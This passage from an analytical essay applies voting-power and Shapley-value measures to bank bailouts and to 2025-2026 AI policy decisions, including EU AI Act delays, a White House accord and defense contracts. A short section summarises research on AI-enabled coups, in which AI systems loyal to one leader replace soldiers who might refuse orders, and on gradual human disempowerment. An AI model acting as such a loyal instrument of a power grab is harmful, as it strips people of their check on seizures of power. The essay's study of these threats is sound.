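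Culpepper and Reinke's comparison of the 2008 bank rescues, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, comes closer to isolating the effect of a firm's alternatives. The American and British governments both wanted healthy banks to join an industry-wide plan to raise capital, because otherwise public money would go only to the weakest banks. In the United States, the nine largest banks all accepted state capital, $125 billion in total, although the head of JP Morgan told his board that the deal was bad for the bank. In Britain, HSBC refused to join, the plan collapsed, and the government put $111 billion into two troubled banks.

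Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks earned their money. HSBC, like the firm that could earn £24 million elsewhere, made most of its revenue outside Britain, so British regulators could do little to its future income. The large American banks had almost no alternative to the American market, so they couldn't risk defying its regulators. If lobbying and donations had decided the matter, healthy American banks, which spent far more on politics, should have done better than British ones. The comparison involves few banks, though, and the two countries differed in other ways.

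Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, describes the dependence between states and firms as mutual, because firms also need access to markets that states regulate. He notes that countries with larger financial sectors had larger bailouts relative to their economies. This fits the idea that states give more to those they depend on more, but a government that cared only about its citizens' savings might have spent the money the same way.

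Woll (2016) studied the same rescues and found that finance was strongest when the banks did not act together. If they were too disorganised to help pay for a rescue, the government had to bear the cost alone. This finding can be reconciled with the case of the two firms that gained by merging. Those firms were substitutes, so merging ended the competition between them. A shared rescue needs contributions from many banks, which makes them more like the software firm and the data centre, and separate firms in that position can hold out for more than a merged one. The extended game therefore provides one possible explanation for Woll's result, but it does not prove that this was the reason in 2008.

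### A firm that never speaks

In the rescue talks, HSBC had to refuse openly. Culpepper and Reinke call this intentional structural power, as distinct from automatic structural power, which works because officials anticipate what a firm would do. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* describes both kinds during Obama's presidency. Companies sometimes deliberately held back investment while demanding policy changes, and at other times officials responded to just a hint of falling business confidence.

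A firm can have influence without giving a hint. Suppose our three legislators want to require the firm to retrain the office's staff, at a cost of £35 million. They think it would refuse, because it can expect only £30 million from the project, so they leave the condition out of the bill. The bill passes unanimously and the firm signs the contract. Anyone who studied the vote would see no conflict or pressure, but the legislators would have included the condition if they had expected the firm to accept it.

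Hacker and Pierson warn that the choice between the available options may matter less than how those options came to be available. They also warn against treating agreement as proof of influence. A company may support a law because it helped to shape it, because it has given up fighting it, or because it has since reorganised its business around it. If the legislators had never wanted the retraining, the firm would have been lucky.

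We can tell silent influence from luck by looking at what happens when the firm's position weakens, for example because a rival enters the market, the state builds its own system, or the firm builds a plant it can't move. If officials then propose conditions they had never mentioned, they had probably been holding back because they feared a refusal. Drafts, internal memos and interviews can show whether they had considered those conditions earlier.

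Officials may also be wrong about what the firm would do. Perhaps it would have paid for the retraining to win later contracts. It still had influence over the bill, because it could have changed the bill by telling legislators it would pay. But influence that rests on a mistaken fear can disappear as soon as someone asks the firm what it would accept. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, objects to making everything depend on what officials think, because in some circumstances markets will punish a policy whatever officials believed. A legislator who had never considered that the firm might refuse would still end up without the £60 million if it did.

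## Which notion fits those who control AI systems

The firm in the retraining example got a better bill without saying anything, and we know why only because we invented the legislators' reasons. The records of real decisions about AI are less complete. AI-holders, the people and firms that control capable AI systems, gained from several government decisions in 2025 and 2026, mostly without having a vote. For each decision, we can ask whether the winners could divide the gain and whether the AI-holders changed the result.

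### A delay that every provider could use

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers originally had until 2 August 2026 to meet them. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses like hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that have their own safety laws, such as toys.

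Parliament and the Council gave AI providers sixteen more months to comply. Those who control AI systems have no vote in either body, but they gained time and saved whatever they would have spent on compliance during it. A provider that uses the extra months doesn't leave fewer for its competitors, so there was no prize to divide, and the notion that fits is influence over outcomes.

Some providers gained more than others, though. A provider that has sold one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, warned that hiring software launched before December 2027 may stay outside the Act indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Suppose compliance costs €300,000 a year. A firm that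 launches in November 2027 avoids that cost until it redesigns its software, while a rival that launches in January 2028 pays from the start. Any number of firms can gain this advantage by launching early, and none needs another's agreement, so although the advantage looks a little like a prize, they have no shares to bargain over.

It is harder to tell whether AI-holders had any influence over the delay. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made the requirements too expensive to meet on time. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), Caroli writes that the package responds to industry demands, but also that the requirements were about to start before the standards were finished. Legislators could have voted for a delay for that second reason without any lobbying. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and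 a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay mainly gave Brussels more time. If she is right, officials had their own reason to wait, and the companies were at least partly lucky.

Soares cites a count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, who found that 69 per cent of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with NGOs. The groups conclude that the package came from the wish-lists of corporate lobbyists. Their figures are good evidence that companies had better access than their critics, but they don't show that any meeting changed an official's mind. Industry didn't get everything it wanted either. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, companies complained that the EU's deregulation was too slow.

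If the standards and authorities are ready by the next deadline, in late 2027, and companies still ask for more time, officials will no longer have their own reason to grant it. A second delay in those conditions would be much stronger evidence of the companies' influence than the first was.

### Texts that changed before adoption

We can also look for influence by comparing a proposal with the final text. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have amended two existing laws, the AI Act and a law on civil aviation. The version that Parliament and the Council adopted also amends a third, on machinery. It exempts AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and obliges the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law.

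According to Caroli, Parliament took industry's side and wanted to exempt all regulated products, including toys and medical devices, but the Council resisted. According to the German report *Trilog-Verhandlungen über gelockerte KI-Regeln gescheitert*, talks collapsed in April 2026 after about twelve hours, with the exemption for industrial AI a central dispute. In the final deal, industry got the exemption only for machinery.

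This is better evidence of influence than the delay, because late standards don't explain why one sector should move permanently to a different law. But the official explanation is that the two laws overlapped, and some legislators may have found that convincing on its own. The obvious beneficiaries are machine makers, many of whom may buy their AI from other companies. A company that develops AI models may have gained from the change without asking for it.

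Negotiators also added a ban, which the Commission hadn't proposed, on tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Caroli attributes the ban to a wave of such images from Grok, xAI's chatbot, the previous winter. An analyst who counted only the machinery exemption would conclude that the text had moved in favour of AI-holders, but the ban moved it against at least one of them.

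Workers also have a stake in the exemption but no vote on it. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to detect a person and doesn't apply the emergency brake. It warns that machinery law currently has no equivalent to the AI Act's requirements. Under the adopted regulation, the new machinery rules should apply by 2 August 2028, when the requirements for other products begin. So the exemption will reduce workers' protection if the Commission misses that date or writes weaker rules, but not necessarily otherwise.

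In the United States, President Trump alone made a decision that changed even more visibly. He postponed an order on AI in May 2026 and signed a new version on 2 June, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports. The order asks companies to give the government early access to their models. The new version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the AI industry.

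The companies succeeded. Every developer can use the shorter period without taking anything from the others, so again there is no prize to share. But the before and after versions don't show who persuaded Trump to make the cut, or whether he would have made it anyway. The gain may also be smaller than it sounds, because the review is voluntary and a company that couldn't accept 90 days could have declined to take part.

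A company's public support for a bill is even weaker evidence of influence, as Hacker and Pierson warned. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. To tell whether they influenced the bills, we would need to know what each company asked for before it announced its support and which clauses changed afterwards.

### A pledge that needed signatures

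On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of it all. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it sets no penalties or timeline.

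This time, AI-holders had something close to a vote, because the president couldn't announce an agreement with companies that refused to sign. We can therefore count him and the six companies as the players in an extended game, but we don't know how many signatures he needed.

If Trump needed all six companies, each was decisive only when he and the other five all agreed. That happens in one of 64 possible cases, so its ψ was 0.016. Its power to prevent the accord was 1, because any company's refusal would have ended it. If he needed only four, a company was decisive when he and exactly three of the other five agreed. That happens in 10 of the 64 cases, so its ψ was 0.16 and its power to prevent the accord was 0.45. The second rule seems closer to the truth, because the accord went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon, neither of which signed even though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the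 heads of Microsoft came to the meeting.

Both calculations give all six companies the same influence. They fail here because they start with a yes or no to the finished text and leave out the influence of those who decided what it said. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He sent the other executives a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. Five anonymous people familiar with the meeting described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and government officials also helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

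We can assess this kind of influence by asking how the text would have changed if the drafter had wanted something else, the method Görlach and Motz proposed for bargaining. Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down AI development. If Zuckerberg had shared Amodei's views, the draft might have contained deadlines or penalties. If Trump and the others would then have refused to sign, Zuckerberg's influence was limited to choosing among the versions they would accept. Amodei signed the real text but told reporters it was only a start, so his signature doesn't show that he got what he wanted.

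The companies' main gain was that Washington has so far responded to a series of safety failures with self-regulation. They can't divide this gain among themselves or keep it from others. If the accord makes a stricter law less likely, Microsoft and Amazon benefit as much as the signatories, though they promised nothing. On the public record, these two companies look lucky, but they may have influenced the text in unreported ways.

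The signatories did get a say in setting standards, which outsiders may not have. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the participating companies will meet regularly to set these standards, and that the government won't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method. The standards could later become law. For now, each company also decides for itself how thoroughly to apply the accord. It is the only voter on that decision, so its ψ is 1.

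### Awards that firms can keep for themselves

With military contracts, by contrast, it makes sense to ask about shares of a prize, because a company can keep what it is paid. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department decided on the awards, and the companies competed for the work and agreed to do it.

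Each company's share of the prize differs from its $200 million award, a quarter of the $800 million total, for two reasons. First, the $200 million was a ceiling. When the department announced OpenAI's award in June, it committed slightly less than $2 million at the start. Second, the company has to do the work. If it spends $150 million to earn $200 million, it gains $50 million, and the department gains whatever the work is worth to it beyond the price. The prize is the sum of those two gains, but only the price is public.

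We can still estimate how the two sides might divide the prize. Suppose the department needs just one company, and *k* companies can do the job equally well. In a random queue of the department and these companies, the department is the pivot unless it comes first, so its share is *k*/(*k* + 1). The companies split the remaining 1/(*k* + 1). A company is decisive only if the department agrees and every other company refuses, so its ψ is 1/2ᵏ.

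| Companies able to do the job | Department's share | Each company's share | Each company's ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The number of suppliers did grow. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security mentions agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on the military's classified networks, but gives no sums. If the eight were interchangeable, each would have very little to bargain with. They probably aren't, because their models have different strengths and the department may want several at once so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. A company whose system can do something no other can would be back in the first row for that task.

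The size of a contract is therefore a poor guide to an AI-holder's share of the prize. A company with a $200 million contract and seven close rivals may be in a weaker position than one with a $10 million contract and no close rivals.

### Changing minds

AI-holders may also be able to persuade people to vote differently. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a changed questionnaire answer because the person has to give up money.

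If two members of the council of three vote by coin toss, persuading the undecided third member to vote yes with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, which is 0.2 times her ψ of 1/2.

An AI system can talk to millions of voters as easily as to one. If we expect a tie, give or take four percentage points (one standard deviation), a one-point shift raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 60 per cent. The same shift would make victory nearly certain if a million voters each tossed a coin, but real electorates don't fit that model. Raising the chance of winning by ten points is a lot of influence for someone without a vote, but it is far from control.

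The experiments also measure what AI systems can do rather than what AI-holders do with them. A system that argues for whatever its user wants gives influence to the user. The company gains influence only if it chooses which side the system takes and people are willing to listen. Rival companies might also argue for opposite sides and cancel out each other's influence. Persuasion by an AI system is not known to have determined any of the decisions described so far, so for now it is better to treat it as a power that AI-holders may have than as one they have used.

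### When institutions no longer need people

Writers on the long-term risks of AI are mostly concerned with influence, even when they discuss income. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people. This could happen without anyone planning it and while elections continue as before. People who lose influence in one area can also become more likely to lose it in another, for instance if companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on changing the law.

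An extended game illustrates the economic part of the argument. Suppose a company's owner and its workers, who bargain as one, can earn £60 million a year together and nothing apart. By symmetry, each side can expect £30 million, a ψ of 1/2. Then an AI firm offers a system that does the same work and would let the owner earn £100 million without the workers.

With three players there are six possible queues. The workers add something only in the queue where they come after the owner and before the AI firm. They add £60 million there, so their Shapley value is a sixth of that, or £10 million. The AI firm's is £30 million and the owner's is £60 million. The workers' Shapley value has fallen by two thirds even though the total has risen by two thirds.

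Even £10 million may be too much. The owner and the AI firm can produce all £100 million without the workers, so no division that gives the workers anything is in the core. The workers also have no influence over the £100 million. They still help the owner, because he can threaten to go back to them if the AI firm asks for too much, but he doesn't have to pay them for that.

Many people, including shareholders and pensioners, receive an income without anyone needing their work. But courts and governments protect those incomes, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments may also come to depend less on ordinary people. Their argument is therefore weaker for a country where voters can still replace the government and a new government can still tax the AI firm. The main disagreement is over how long that would last, which cannot be calculated from a voting rule.

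Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Seizing power has usually required soldiers and officials to follow orders, and enough of them could stop the attempt by refusing. AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that obstacle. This is again a change in influence, but it wouldn't show up in the Penrose measure for a parliament, because the members would keep the same votes under the same rule while their decisions stopped mattering.

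Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a formal measure of power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They want AI systems to protect and increase people's power, which requires defining it. Their measure is based on how well each person could pursue a wide variety of possible goals, given that people don't always act rationally. It then combines everyone's results in a way that penalizes inequality.

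Their measure is closer to influence than to prize share, since it concerns what people could achieve if they tried. It is also much broader than ψ, which covers a single yes-or-no outcome. Because of this breadth, an analyst needs a model of the world and a list of goals, and both require judgment. Someone with money but no say in government would score well if most of the listed goals were things to buy, but badly if most were laws to change.

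### Forty per cent of the income

There is a good case that share of the prize is the right notion of power for those who control AI systems. Counting votes gives them zero power over almost every public decision, including the decisions that make them rich. A game extended beyond the vote can include what counting votes leaves out, such as how much a government's only possible supplier could demand.

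The case for influence is that control doesn't always bring income. Suppose a company gives its AI system to every hospital in a country for free, and the hospitals can no longer work without it. The company earns nothing, but it could close the hospitals tomorrow, and no one could tell this from its accounts. The signatories of the September accord didn't earn anything directly from it either, yet the standards they write may bind the whole industry.

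In the opposite case, suppose the owner and the AI firm from the earlier example voluntarily give their former workers £40 million of the £100 million every year, and can stop whenever they like. The workers used to receive £30 million, so they are now better off, with 40 per cent of a larger income. But they can no longer stop production by walking out, and they have no other way to change what happens.

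The workers clearly seem not to have gained power, though measuring power by income would imply that they had. The payments depend on what the owner and the AI firm want, and would not change if the workers wanted something different. The workers are like the landowner behind the flood barrier, whose gains were predictable but gave him no power.

A defender of prize share can reply that the £40 million was not properly a share of a prize, because the workers aren't among the winners who divide the money. The Shapley value gives them £10 million and the core gives them nothing, whatever they actually receive. The workers would then have little or no power under both I-power and P-power. This reply is correct, and it means that nobody should infer prize share from a set of accounts. It also makes the measure much less appealing in practice, because income is easy to look up, while finding out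 who could do without whom takes considerable research.

Another objection is that money can buy influence. With £40 million a year, the workers could pay for lawyers and campaigns, or buy votes, which can be cheap. The example assumes that they can't change anything, but real recipients might be able to if they acted before the payments stopped. Income is therefore worth tracking as a possible source of influence, especially if the recipients can save it.

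The workers would have to hurry, because if there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the payments end for good, they can expect only about £14 million in the tenth year (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35). Even if the owner and the AI firm were certain to pay forever, the workers still couldn't ask for a different amount or for anything other than money.

For AI-holders, influence should come first. Most of the gains in the documented cases were rules and exemptions that nobody could divide, and the main question about each was whether the AI-holders had changed the result. Prize share is useful for contracts and for other deals where a government needs a particular company's system. Influence should also come first for the people affected by AI-holders' power. If a law guaranteed the workers their 40 per cent and required their consent for any change, they would still get £40 million a year, but they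 could prevent any cut.
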